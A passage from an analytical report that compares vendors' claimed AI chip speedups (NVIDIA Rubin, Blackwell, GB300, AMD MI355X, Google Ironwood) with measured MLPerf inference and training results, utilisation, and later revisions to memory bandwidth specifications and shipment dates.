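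The November results in MLPerf Endpoints look very different. The tenfold gain per watt that Koparkar reported comes from Kimi K3, "at the same response speed". The footnote gives the details:

| | Rubin | GB300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 32 | 48 |
| Requests in progress | 1,024 | 48 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| End-to-end tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Longest wait for a first token, excluding the slowest tenth of requests | 4.7 s | 2.3 s |
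| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |

These figures give ratios of 11 per kilowatt and 28 per GPU. The response speeds differ slightly because NVIDIA compared the two systems at a shared minimum of 50 tokens per second. GB300 could probably have served a few more users at 50.4, which would reduce both ratios somewhat.

GB300 was handling only one request per GPU, so it was probably near the end of its curve or running immature software for Kimi K3. Its 60 kW is 1.25 kW per GPU, below the chip's maximum, while Rubin's figure is 3.15 kW per GPU, well above its chip's maximum. Either the GB300s ran far below full power or the two figures count different things. Using GB300's full power in the comparison would make Rubin's lead larger, so this discrepancy doesn't inflate NVIDIA's claim. MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, while Rubin's was still provisional.

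### Blackwell's thirty times, two years on

At GTC in March 2024, Jensen Huang claimed that Blackwell would run inference up to 30 times as fast as the H100. In MLPerf Inference v5.0, published in April 2025, a GB200 rack ran Llama 3.1 405B about 30 times as fast as an eight-GPU H200 server. The rack had nine times as many GPUs, so each GPU was only a little over three times as fast. Later that year, NVIDIA reported that GB300 was 4.7 times as fast per GPU as the Hopper generation on DeepSeek-R1 in the offline test and 5.2 times in the server test. MLCommons had not verified the Hopper figures.

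SemiAnalysis concluded that Huang had promised less than Blackwell delivered, though these results might suggest that he had exaggerated. It had measured a gap of up to 55 times between GB200 racks and the H100 at 75 tokens per second per user.

NVIDIA's performance hub shows how a modest gain in hardware turns into a multiple of this size. It compares the H200 with GB300, using InferenceX data:

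| | Gain listed by NVIDIA | GB300 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of one GPU, in tokens per second | 65x | 6,000 | 90 |
| Output of one megawatt, in tokens per second | 50x | 2.8 million | 54,000 |
| Cost of a million tokens | 35x lower | $0.12 | $4.20 |
| Cost of running one GPU for an hour | 2x higher | $2.65 | $1.41 |
| Peak compute per dollar | 2x | 5.6 | 2.8 |

NVIDIA's cost figure for the GB300 is for a speed of 116 tokens per second per user. If the H200 ran at a similar speed, it was serving less than one user per GPU, or about six on an eight-GPU server, while each GB300 was serving about 50. Peak compute per dollar only doubled, but the H200 servers were close to their limit with a large mixture-of-experts model.

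A forecaster in 2024 who took the 30-fold claim as the growth in inference capacity would therefore have overestimated the growth for bulk work by a factor of six or more. The claim did reflect a real change in the cost of serving large models quickly, so it was not only marketing.

### What AMD and Google compare

AMD's claims tend to be smaller because it has mostly compared servers of the same size. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference* reports that in April 2026 AMD advertised its MI355X as having 3.1 times the throughput of its previous chip, the MI325X, on Llama 2 70B. That model has 70 billion weights and fits on one GPU, so the test is weak evidence of how well the chips work together on the much larger models of 2026. AMD lists efficient 4-bit arithmetic among the software features behind its results, so a smaller number format probably accounts for part of the gain.

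AMD also tuned some results further before comparing them with NVIDIA's B200 and B300, so MLPerf's review did not cover those figures. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel all used different systems, models and scenarios in that round, and each presented its numbers to suit its own strengths.

A comparison can also control for one item on the checklist and still favour one side. In *The Iron(wood) Throne*, Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) reported that Google's Ironwood TPU gave up to 50% better performance per dollar than the B200 and B300 on Qwen 3.5 397B, with single-turn requests and every chip running in FP8. The comparison is fair for chips running in FP8. However, Blackwell's peak rate is two to three times as high in NVFP4 as in FP8, so Ironwood's advantage would probably shrink or disappear for an operator willing to serve the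 model in 4 bits.

### NVIDIA's case for fast serving

NVIDIA argues that demand is moving toward the fast end of the curve. It cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, showing that an agentic request uses about 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat. NVIDIA's *New SemiAnalysis InferenceX Data* reports that programming makes up about half of AI queries, up from 11% within a year. Quilici and colleagues agree that long agentic sessions now dominate inference traffic.

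Speed matters more to an agent than to a reader because an agent has to wait for the model at every step. An agent that generates 50,000 tokens during a task needs about 17 minutes at 50 tokens per second and under six at 150, not counting the time its tools take. Rubin can also reach speeds that Blackwell cannot. SemiAnalysis estimates that Rubin can serve DeepSeek-R1 at 350 tokens per second per user for $4.18 per million output tokens.

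The main objection is that few customers buy such speeds today. In July 2026, Ibarra and colleagues described 150 tokens per second as about 50% faster than the "fast mode" of frontier models, which puts fast modes at about 100. At that speed, Rubin's lead over GB300 on DeepSeek-R1 was about twofold per megawatt. NVIDIA's argument is stronger for larger models, since the gap on Kimi K3 was much bigger at only 50 tokens per second.

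A paying customer's result falls between the two. According to iXBT's October report on the NVIDIA Rubin racks in CoreWeave's cloud, the coding company Cognition got up to 4.8 times the token throughput of a GB200 rack when serving its SWE-2 model. At 3.4 kW per Rubin GPU and 1.87 kW per GB200 GPU, that would be about 2.7 times the throughput per megawatt. GB200 is also an easier baseline to beat than GB300.

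A forecaster who expects some demand for very fast answers can weight the gains by how much power each kind of service uses. Suppose a GB300 site spends a fifth of its power on fast answers, where Rubin is 30 times as efficient, and the rest on ordinary ones, where Rubin is twice as efficient. Rubin could do the same work with 0.2/30 + 0.8/2, or about 41%, of the power, an overall gain of about 2.5 times. Raising the thirtyfold figure to 67 would barely change this result. The overall gain would rise more if fast answers used a larger share of the power, or if Rubin's gain on ordinary answers were larger.

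### Software gains after launch

Vendors' early measurements can turn out too low because software for a new chip improves quickly. According to InferenceX data on NVIDIA's performance hub, the cost of running gpt-oss-120B on a B200 fell from $0.11 to $0.02 per million tokens within two months of launch. GB200's token output rose fourfold in three months. CoreWeave saw substantial gains on GB200 in the months after installing it and expects the same from Rubin.

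Some apparent hardware progress comes from software. electrikman.ru's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 впервые протестировали в MLPerf Inference 6.1* (2026) reports MLCommons' finding that the best server result per chip on DeepSeek-R1 was 5.7 times as high in September 2026 as a year earlier. MLCommons attributes the gain to a combination of newer chips, lower precision and better software. GB300 alone had already improved 2.7 times on that test by April. If the best result of 2025 came from GB300, which is likely, the move to Rubin contributed a factor of only about 2.1.

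Rubin may gain less from software than Blackwell did. Programs written for the Hopper generation's tensor cores didn't run on Blackwell, so engineers had to rewrite them, and much of Blackwell's early improvement probably came from finishing that work. Ibarra and colleagues report that Rubin can reuse Blackwell's programs, which makes it faster to deploy but also means its first results are closer to what it can eventually do.

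They still expect Rubin's lead to widen, because engineers have yet to tune those programs for the new chip and no software yet supports some of its features. One such feature is a format that stores each weight as a 3-bit index into a small table of values. It takes 3.125 bits per weight in total, compared with about 4.5 for NVFP4, so the chip would read about 30% less weight data for each token. The effect on accuracy will depend on how well the tables fit each model's weights.

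Older chips also keep improving, although more slowly. NVIDIA reported software gains of up to 1.6 times between MLPerf Inference v6.0 and v6.1, after a 2.7-fold gain on GB300 in the previous six months. A forecaster should therefore compare both products on current software to estimate what a buyer gains today, or compare both at the same age to estimate how one launch compares with another. The tenfold claim of July instead compared a new chip on current software with an old chip on its first release, which counts a year of software improvements to the old chip as gains from the new hardware.

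## Announced and measured training speed

Rubin's measured gains are smaller and vary much less in training than in serving. In MLPerf Training v6.1, NVIDIA reported that Rubin racks trained seven models 1.4 to 2 times as fast per GPU as GB300 racks. From the datasheets, a forecaster could have expected 1.6 times (BF16), 2.3 times (dense NVFP4) or 3.5 times (dense FP8).

### Calculating a speedup per GPU

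MLPerf publishes a training time for each system, but systems differ in their number of GPUs. Multiplying the time by the number of GPUs gives the GPU-minutes a run used. Dividing the older product's GPU-minutes by the newer product's gives the speedup per GPU. NVIDIA calculates its per-GPU figures in an equivalent way and notes that they are not an official MLPerf metric.

The result is fair only if both entries trained the same model to the same target, in the same round, on about the same number of GPUs. Six entries for DeepSeek-V3 show how much this matters:

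| System | Round | GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | 256 | 16.12 | 4,130 |
| Rubin (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,240 |
| GB300 (Google Cloud) | November 2026 | 256 | 31.96 | 8,180 |
| GB300 (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,220 |
| GB300 (NVIDIA) | November 2026 | 10,240 | 1.38 | 14,130 |
| GB300 (CoreWeave) | June 2026 | 2,048 | 5.54 | 11,350 |

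The ratio between the two 1,024-GPU entries is 8,220 ÷ 4,240, or 1.94, which NVIDIA rounds to 2. The ratio for the 256-GPU entries is 1.98. Noise on such MLPerf tests is about ±5%, so the two results agree within that margin.

Using the last two rows for comparison would make Rubin look much better. The 1,024 Rubin GPUs are 2.7 times as fast per GPU as those in CoreWeave's June entry, because that entry used older software and twice as many chips. They are 3.3 times as fast per GPU as those in NVIDIA's 10,240-GPU entry, even though both results come from the same round. When a fixed job is split among more GPUs, each does less arithmetic between exchanges of data, but the delays in each exchange hardly shrink.

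Large clusters also tend to train on more examples per step (a larger batch), and beyond some point the extra examples do little to improve the model. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Results Discussion* (2026), the server maker HPE reports that a single GB300 rack took 475 minutes to train Llama 3.1 405B to the target. On the same hardware, HPE cut this to 158 minutes by shortening the warm-up at the start of training, and to 50 minutes by also using a smaller batch. The two faster runs were in the open division.

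Units and labels need checking too. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.0* gives the DeepSeek-V3 times in seconds, but the numbers match those CoreWeave reports in minutes. ASUS reports 84.85 for an eight-GPU server on DeepSeek-V3, a test that took 256 GB300s half an hour. The number is probably its time on the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B, which took another company 83.62 minutes on similar hardware. Lambda, a cloud provider, describes a drop from 14.25 to 11.59 minutes as training "18.7% faster", but 18.7% is the reduction in time, and the speed rose by 23%.

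### Specified and measured gains

The table compares dense peak rates with measured speedups per GPU. The specified gain is for the lowest-precision format that the runs probably used.

| Step | Test | Specified gain | Measured gain | Measured ÷ specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to B200, before 4-bit training | Llama 3.1 405B | 2.5x | 2.1x | 84% |
| Hopper in FP8 to B200 in NVFP4 | Llama 3.1 405B | 5.1x | 3.0x | 59% |
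| B200 to B300, eight-GPU servers | Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS 20B | 1.5x | 1.15x | 77% |
| GB200 to GB300, racks | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.5x | 1.4x to 1.65x | 94% to 110% |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3x | 1.9x | 83% |
| GB300 to Rubin | six other tests | 2.3x | 1.4x to 1.6x | 60% to 69% |
| GB200 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.5x | 2.7x | 77% |
| GB200 to Rubin | Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5x | 1.9x | 55% |

Except for the GB200 to GB300 step, the measured training gain was 55 to 85% of the specified gain. These are only a few steps from one vendor, and several compare entries from different companies. They still suggest that multiplying the dense ratio, in the format developers will use, by about 0.7 is a rough correction for the next NVIDIA generation.

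#### From Hopper to Blackwell

The first two rows come from the same set of results. In November 2025, NVIDIA trained Llama 3.1 405B on 2,560 Blackwell GPUs in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as on the same number of Hopper GPUs. Blackwell's speed per GPU had risen by 42% since the previous round. Without that improvement, Blackwell would have been about 2.1 times as fast as Hopper (3 ÷ 1.42).

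Most of the 42% probably came from training in NVFP4, which NVIDIA used in MLPerf for the first time in that round. NVFP4 doubles the B200's peak rate over FP8, so it could account for the whole gain if matrix multiplications had taken about 60% of the training time. NVIDIA also credits general software improvements, so the matrix multiplications probably took less than that. NVIDIA kept the last few training steps in FP8 to recover accuracy, a practice it calls healing.

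#### From GB200 to GB300

A B300 has 1.5 times the B200's peak NVFP4 rate and no advantage in BF16, FP8 or memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* nevertheless claims that GB300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as GB200 racks at the same scale in June 2026. The results that Hardwareluxx picked out support it, and the gap widens as clusters grow:

| GPUs | GB200, minutes | GB300, minutes | Ratio |
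|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 7.84 | 5.54 | 1.42 |
| 4,096 | 4.83 | 3.09 | 1.56 |
| 8,192 | 3.34 | 2.02 | 1.65 |

The GB300 beat its specified gain because more than peak compute changed. NVIDIA attributes the lead to a higher power limit and 50% more memory. With more memory, developers can split a model among fewer GPUs, which reduces the time chips spend idle waiting for data from one another. The B300 also computes the exponentials in attention twice as fast. Some of the gap at 8,192 GPUs may be due to different companies running the two entries, NVIDIA for the GB200 and CoreWeave for the GB300.

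The advantage was much smaller in ordinary servers. With 64 GPUs, CoreWeave's B200s trained Llama 3.1 8B in 16.54 minutes and GPT-OSS 20B in 26.98 minutes. Nebius' *MLPerf® Training 6.0* lists 14.42 and 23.48 minutes for B300s, making them 1.15 times as fast on both tests. Several other entrants said they trained in FP8 on NVIDIA chips. If Nebius did too, the B300's extra 4-bit circuitry went unused in these runs.

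Nebius also tested the B300 chip in both a GB300 rack and an eight-GPU server. The rack was 11 to 12% faster on two language models, almost exactly the 11% difference in peak rates. It was 18% faster on an image model trained on 32 GPUs, probably because the servers had to exchange data over a slower network.

#### From Blackwell to Rubin

A speedup calculated from a mix of number formats predicts Rubin's training results better than any single datasheet figure. With the earlier mix of 85% NVFP4 and 15% BF16, peak rates make Rubin 1.9 times as fast as a B300 and 2.3 times as fast as a B200. The measured speedups on DeepSeek-V3 were 1.9 and 2.7. The close match with the B300 is partly luck, since the real mix is unknown and NVIDIA has been moving more of the 16-bit work to 8 bits.

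A forecaster using the FP8 ratio of 3.5 would have overestimated Rubin's gain over the GB300 by a factor of about two. Dense FP8 is still a reasonable basis for comparing the B200 with Rubin, but only if the forecaster corrects for the work that stays in 16 bits.

Rubin's gain per watt may be close to zero on some tests. The median of NVIDIA's seven speedups is 1.5, and Rubin's maximum power is 1.6 times the GB300's. If Rubin ran at its 1,800 W setting instead, its median performance per watt would be about 1.2 times the GB300's. These figures could improve, since NVIDIA says unverified reruns on newer software have already shortened Rubin's times on three of the tests.

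### How much comes from software

Software can change training speed as much as a new chip does. NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that a GB300's speed on DeepSeek-V3 had risen from 1,298 to 1,648 TFLOP/s within three months, a gain of 1.27 times on unchanged hardware. It listed several improvements:

- Running the whole training step on the GPU, without waiting for the server's processor, and combining small programs gave more than 8%.
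- Faster routing of tokens to experts gave 5%.
- Overlapping communication with computation gave 8%.
- Dividing the model's layers more evenly among groups of GPUs gave 4%.

These four gains multiply to 1.27, but NVIDIA does not present them as a full breakdown. It also moved the attention arithmetic from 16 to 8 bits.

The fastest DeepSeek-V3 training time on 8,192 GB300s fell from 2.02 minutes in June to 1.53 minutes in November, a further speedup of about 1.3 times. Hardwareluxx puts the software gains between the two rounds at 20 to 85% for NVIDIA, depending on the model, and about 20% for AMD. It also reports that coding agents now monitor training runs and adjust the low-level programs.

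Comparing chips across rounds can therefore make a newer chip look slower than an older one. In November, CoreWeave trained GPT-OSS 20B on 72 GB200s in 17.18 minutes. The fastest June result for 72 of the newer GB300s was 18.05 minutes.

### AMD and Google

AMD said in June 2026 that its MI355X was competitive with NVIDIA's B200 in training, but gave no ratio in its statement to MLCommons. The claim covers two tests, pretraining Llama 3.1 8B and fine-tuning Llama 2 70B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. *Technical Dive into AMD's MLPerf Training v6.0 Submission* (Arunachalam, Hodak, et al., 2026) describes a third AMD test, which trains an image model. None of the three tests uses a large mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, so they provide little evidence about how AMD's chips would perform in a frontier training run.

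AMD also reported that the MI355X was 3.5 times as fast on the Llama 2 test as the MI300X had been a year earlier. That speedup comes from a new chip, a year of software work and a switch from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers. AMD (2026) describes the 4-bit recipe as new in this round. Ten partners entered AMD systems, and their results on the two language models were within 6% of AMD's own, which is good evidence that customers can get similar speeds.

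In November, Hardwareluxx compared eight-accelerator systems on the Llama 2 test. Rubin came first, followed by the GB300, the MI355X, the MI350X and an H200 server. The MI355X was about 20% faster than the MI350X. The ranking did not include a B200, so it cannot be used to check AMD's claim.

Google entered only NVIDIA hardware in the June round. In November, it published results for its Ironwood TPU, including a DeepSeek-V3 run that took 1.70 minutes on 8,192 chips. The same number of GB300s took 1.53 minutes, so the GB300 was 1.11 times as fast per chip. The GB300's peak FP8 rate is 1.08 times Ironwood's, but its peak NVFP4 rate is more than three times Ironwood's FP8 rate. At this scale, a forecast based on the 4-bit peak would have greatly overstated the GB300's lead in training speed.

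Google advertised 96% scaling efficiency up to 4,096 chips. IT之家's *谷歌第七代自研 Ironwood TPU 交卷* lists the training times at all three sizes, which show that quadrupling the chips from 2,048 to 8,192 made training only 2.96 times as fast, an efficiency of 74%.

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak rate that a workload achieves. To calculate it for training, a developer counts the operations needed per token, multiplies by the tokens each chip processes per second, and divides by the peak rate.

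A common rule of thumb is six operations per active weight per token. The forward pass takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about four. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, so the rule gives 222 billion operations per token. NVIDIA's June figures, 1,648 TFLOP/s and 6,338 tokens per second per GPU, imply 260 billion. The difference probably comes from the arithmetic in attention, which the rule leaves out.

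The result depends heavily on which peak goes in the denominator. For the same GB300 run:

| Peak rate | Utilisation at 1,298 TFLOP/s | Utilisation at 1,648 TFLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, 2.5 PFLOP/s | 52% | 66% |
| FP8, 5 PFLOP/s | 26% | 33% |
| NVFP4, 15 PFLOP/s | 9% | 11% |

A utilisation figure published without its number format is almost useless for forecasting. Readers can also easily confuse utilisation with the share of time that chips are busy. Google reports that in a reinforcement learning test, the Ironwood chips doing the training waited less than 3% of the time, but they could still have been running far below their peak rate.

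Dividing the measured speedup between two products by the increase in peak rate gives the ratio of their utilisations, even when nobody publishes the utilisations themselves. On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin's measured speedup over the GB300 was 1.94-fold, while its FP8 peak was 3.5 times as high. Its FP8 utilisation was therefore about 55% of the GB300's, or about 18% if the GB300 achieved 33%. A forecaster who assumed the GB300's FP8 utilisation for Rubin would estimate nearly twice as much compute as the run delivered.

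### What lowers it

Communication is a major overhead in training mixture-of-experts models, because each GPU must send tokens to whichever GPUs hold the right experts. When many GPUs send to a popular expert at once, the network becomes congested. NVIDIA runs most of this communication at the same time as arithmetic, which hides the delay as long as the arithmetic takes longer. Faster tensor cores shorten the arithmetic, so the delay is harder to hide. Cisco, which entered clusters linked by Ethernet, got 76 to 80% scaling efficiency in June when it doubled the number of GPUs for language model pretraining.

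Training a large model can also leave some GPUs idle. Developers often assign groups of layers to different GPUs, which pass their results from one to the next, so the faster GPUs have to wait for the slowest. DeepSeek-V3 is hard to divide evenly because its first three layers have a different design from the rest and its final stage does extra work. NVIDIA reduced the imbalance to below 1%.

Memory capacity, like memory bandwidth, can limit training speed. Training must store intermediate results from the forward pass until the backward pass needs them, and if they don't fit, the GPU has to discard some and recompute them. The extra arithmetic takes up GPU time without advancing the training run.

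Chips with similar arithmetic units can train at different speeds because they draw different amounts of power. The benchmarking company Krai found that GH200 systems, which combine a Hopper GPU with an NVIDIA CPU, took 30 to 35% longer to fine-tune Llama 2 70B than the same number of H200s. The GH200s drew about 510 W each and the H200s about 700 W, and Krai considers this difference the main reason for the gap.

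Failures matter most in long runs on large clusters. Suppose each GPU, with its share of the surrounding equipment, fails once every five years. A cluster of 100,000 would then have a failure about every 26 minutes. If each failure took up five minutes in lost work and restarting, the cluster would lose about 16% of its time. NVIDIA's software reduces the loss by detecting slow machines early and resuming from a saved copy of the training state. At the same failure rate, a two-minute MLPerf run on 8,192 GPUs would have less than a 1% chance of a failure.

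### A quarter of the GPUs

NVIDIA projects that Rubin needs a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a mixture-of-experts model with 10 trillion parameters on 100 trillion tokens in one month. No measured result comes close to that size. Training such a model in a month would take about 90,000 GB300s if it used the same share of its weights per token as DeepSeek-V3 and each GB300 sustained NVIDIA's June speed of 1,648 TFLOP/s. NVIDIA's largest Rubin entry in MLPerf Training used 1,024 GPUs on a model with 671 billion parameters.

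The results so far suggest a smaller saving. On DeepSeek-V3, Rubin was 2.7 times as fast as the GB200 and 1.9 times as fast as the GB300 at the same GPU count. If clusters scaled perfectly, Rubin would need 37% as many GPUs as the GB200 and 52% as many as the GB300. The datasheet specifications don't imply a reduction to a quarter as many GPUs either. Rubin has 3.5 times the B200's dense FP8 and NVFP4 compute and 2.4 times its memory bandwidth at the revised 19.2 TB/s (2.75 times at the 22 TB/s first announced). Its NVLink bandwidth is 1.7 or 2 times the B200's, because NVIDIA lists 3 TB/s on one page and 3.6 TB/s on another.

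The fixed deadline could account for the difference, because the Blackwell cluster has to be larger to finish in the same month, and larger clusters waste more time. With a 2.7-fold advantage at equal size, the claim holds if quadrupling the number of GB200s makes training no more than 2.7 times as fast. In the June results, going from 2,048 to 8,192 GB200s made DeepSeek-V3 training 2.3 times as fast, which meets that condition, but going from 512 to 2,048 made it 3.5 times as fast, which does not.

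Those runs lasted minutes and used a much smaller model, however. Each GPU does more arithmetic between data exchanges when training a model of 10 trillion parameters, so a cluster of 90,000 GPUs may scale better than the June results imply. Training a model that large also sends far more data between racks, which could make scaling worse. The claim is plausible for a GB200 baseline but hard to defend for a GB300 one. The measured factors of 1.9 and 2.7 are safer for forecasting until someone publishes a Rubin run on tens of thousands of GPUs.

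### What MLPerf Training leaves out

MLPerf tests cover only a tiny part of a real training run. At NVIDIA's June speed, 1,024 GB300s would process about 3 billion tokens in eight minutes, or roughly 0.016% of the 20 trillion that NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. MLCommons says it chose a "representative sliver" of training for its GPT-OSS 20B benchmark to keep costs down. A test this short can measure the speed of a training step, but it doesn't show whether a low-precision format stays stable for weeks.

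Vendors also tune their entries heavily, and most customers can't spend as much effort on their own models. Partner results suggest the tuning carries over well when customers run the same benchmark. Nebius' 72-GPU results in June were within 3.1% of the fastest GB300 times. CoreWeave's 256 Rubin GPUs took 17.65 minutes on DeepSeek-V3, about 9% longer than NVIDIA's. A developer with an unusual architecture could fall much further short of the vendor's speed.

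Rubin's gain over the GB300 also depended on the test, ranging from 1.4 times on reinforcement learning and recommendation models to 2 times on DeepSeek-V3, the result in NVIDIA's headline. The reinforcement learning test combines serving with training, because the system generates answers with Qwen3.5 397B and then trains on them. It also scaled badly, with 1,024 Rubin GPUs finishing in 10.44 minutes, only 2.2 times as fast as CoreWeave's 256 GB200s. As developers use more of their compute for this kind of training, pretraining results will be less useful for estimating the total gain.

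Some gaps between vendors remain. AMD entered nothing for DeepSeek-V3 or Qwen3.5 in November, and its largest entry in June trained an image model on 512 of the older MI300X chips. AMD described that entry as "matching" NVIDIA's largest on the same test, by which it meant the number of GPUs, not the training time.

According to Hardwareluxx, the June results were the first to include the number format each entry used, and MLCommons will require that information in future rounds. Forecasters will therefore be able to compare a measured speedup with the peak rate in the same format, without guessing which datasheet figure applies.

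## How specifications and dates change before delivery

A forecaster who corrects for utilisation can still start from the wrong peak figure, because vendors change their specifications before customers receive the chips. NVIDIA gave four successive figures for Rubin's memory bandwidth between March 2025 and September 2026. The first turned out to be about a third too low and the third about 15% too high. Vendors have also changed delivery dates and, according to press reports, whole designs.

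### Rubin's memory bandwidth

Rubin uses HBM4, the latest generation of stacked memory. Each HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, called pins, so a package's memory bandwidth in bytes per second is

number of stacks × 2,048 × bits per second per pin ÷ 8

JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025 with speeds of up to 8 Gb/s per pin. Rubin has eight HBM4 stacks, which would give it 16.4 TB/s at that speed. The table shows the pin speed for each of NVIDIA's bandwidth figures.

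| Date | Bandwidth per GPU | Speed per pin | Compared with the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 13 TB/s | 6.4 Gb/s | 20% below |
| September 2025 | 20.5 TB/s | 10 Gb/s | 25% above |
| January 2026 | 22 TB/s | 10.75 Gb/s | 34% above |
| September 2026 | 19.2 TB/s | 9.4 Gb/s | 17% above |

*Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) reported the first increase, and NVIDIA confirmed it while presenting a different chip. Competition with AMD probably drove both increases. TweakTown's *NVIDIA upgrades Vera Rubin HBM4 bandwidth by 10%* describes the January change as a way to stay ahead of AMD's MI455X, then listed at 19.6 TB/s.

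The higher figures depended on memory makers exceeding the industry standard. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026) describes the warnings that followed. In September 2025 the market research firm TrendForce wrote that NVIDIA might drop the faster memory, or reserve it for some products, if supplies fell short or costs rose too far. By January 2026, according to TrendForce, NVIDIA was asking for more than 11 Gb/s and all three HBM makers were redesigning their chips. An NVIDIA spokesperson replied that the suppliers were on track for production shipments, which did not settle how fast the memory would run. In March, six months before NVIDIA changed its own figure, a SemiAnalysis note put early shipments at about 20 TB/s, within about 4% of the final figure.

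Fast HBM4 existed by then. Samsung began shipping stacks at 11.7 Gb/s per pin in February, and Tom's Hardware's *Micron enters high-volume production of HBM4 for Nvidia Vera Rubin* (2026) gives a bandwidth of more than 2.8 TB/s for each Micron stack. Eight such stacks would supply over 22 TB/s. The problem was probably that the makers could not produce enough fast stacks. Memory chips from the same production line differ in the speed they can sustain, so a buyer who accepts a lower speed can use more of the output. In February, TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumor* reported an analyst's claim that NVIDIA was lowering its speed requirement for this reason. NVIDIA has not confirmed the claim.

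### The September revision

NVIDIA changed its product pages without a press release or explanation. Spheron's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 guide* (2026) copied the 22 TB/s figure from NVIDIA's page on 16 August. According to TechRadar, Wccftech used archived copies to place the edit between 1 and 11 September. The change drew little notice until 26 October, when IT Home's *英伟达下调 Rubin GPU 系统 HBM 与 NVLink 带宽，网络带宽提升* compared NVIDIA's October documents with copies from June. NVIDIA does announce some changes. Its Rubin launch post (NVIDIA, 2026) opens with a dated note that the platform gained a seventh chip in March.

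Memory bandwidth was one of several figures that moved:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rack: memory bandwidth per GPU | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | −13% |
| Rack: NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 3.6 TB/s | 3 TB/s | −17% |
| Rack: network bandwidth per GPU | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | +12.5% |
| Eight-GPU board: memory bandwidth | 176 TB/s | 130 TB/s | −26% |
| Eight-GPU board: memory capacity | 2.3 TB | 2 TB | −13% |
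| Eight-GPU board: NVLink bandwidth | 28.8 TB/s | 24 TB/s | −17% |
| Eight-GPU board: dense NVFP4 | 280 PFLOP/s | 270 PFLOP/s | −4% |
| Eight-GPU board: dense FP8 | 140 PFLOP/s | 130 PFLOP/s | −7% |

The new totals for the eight-GPU board work out to about 16.25 TB/s of bandwidth and 250 GB of memory per GPU. TechRadar offers two explanations. NVIDIA may be fitting eight smaller stacks that run at almost the standard 8 Gb/s, or it may be disabling one of the eight stacks, as it disabled one on the 80 GB H100. The second explanation fits the capacity better. Seven 36 GB stacks, the size used in the rack version, hold 252 GB, while eight stacks would each have to hold an unusual 31 GB. NVIDIA has not said which it chose.

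Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* attributes the cut in NVLink bandwidth to a different cause, signal integrity, meaning whether a signal is still readable after crossing connectors and cables. NVIDIA reportedly could not guarantee this at 56 GHz and lowered the frequency to 47 GHz. That 16% reduction closely matches the bandwidth cut, which makes the account plausible, though NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

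Press accounts of the revision also disagree about compute. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* called the figures final and reported that AI compute had not changed. This is true of the rack, where each GPU keeps its 35 dense PFLOP/s, but IT Home and TechRadar found lower training figures for the eight-GPU board. A forecaster who checked only the rack page would have missed the largest cuts.

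NVIDIA's rack page still advertises up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack and a tenth of the cost per token, with a note that performance is subject to change. NVIDIA has not said whether it recalculated these projections with the lower bandwidth. Its engineers argued in July that generating tokens depends on how efficiently programs use the memory, not on peak bandwidth, and the old projections may still hold for some workloads. But slower memory lowers the maximum speed each user can get, and the tenfold claims are for highly interactive services. The revision matters less for benchmark results, which are measured on real hardware at its actual memory speed.

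### AMD's wider memory

AMD reached a higher bandwidth than Rubin's without asking its suppliers for unusually fast parts, because the MI455X has 12 HBM4 stacks to Rubin's eight. Those stacks hold 432 GB and provide 23.3 TB/s, which by the formula above takes about 7.6 Gb/s per pin, below the standard's speed. AMD raised its bandwidth figure from 19.6 TB/s before launch, but the earlier figure implied only 6.4 Gb/s per pin, so the increase stayed within the standard.

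When AMD launched its Helios rack in July 2026, it advertised 6% more memory bandwidth than NVIDIA's rack. NVIDIA then lowered its own figure, which widened the gap to 19%. No published benchmark has yet tested either company's figure. Each AMD GPU also uses 50% more HBM stacks than NVIDIA's, and HBM is scarce. Forecasters can therefore be more confident about the speed of AMD's memory than about how many GPUs AMD can supply with it.

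### Blackwell's production problem

Blackwell reached customers late because of a manufacturing fault, but its main specifications stayed the same. In May 2024, two months after the launch, Jensen Huang told investors that production shipments would begin in the quarter ending in July and increase in the following quarter. In August, press reports described a design flaw that would delay the chip by three months or more. NVIDIA then told investors that it had changed the chip's mask to improve the yield (the share of chips that work) and would begin to ramp up production in the quarter from November to January.

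The ramp therefore slipped by about one quarter. In October 2024, Huang acknowledged the flaw and said that it was entirely NVIDIA's fault, and that the design worked but too few chips came out usable. NVIDIA said that the fix required no change to how the chip functioned. Outsiders could not have foreseen such a fault from the datasheet, and NVIDIA confirmed it only after the press had reported it.

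### How long Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin took

NVIDIA's quarterly results show when a new generation starts bringing in revenue and when it accounts for more than half of new spending. The table uses each generation's formal launch date and the quarters in which NVIDIA reported these later stages.

| | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2022 | March 2024 | January 2026 |
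| First production shipments | about October 2022 | November 2024 to January 2025 | August to October 2026 |
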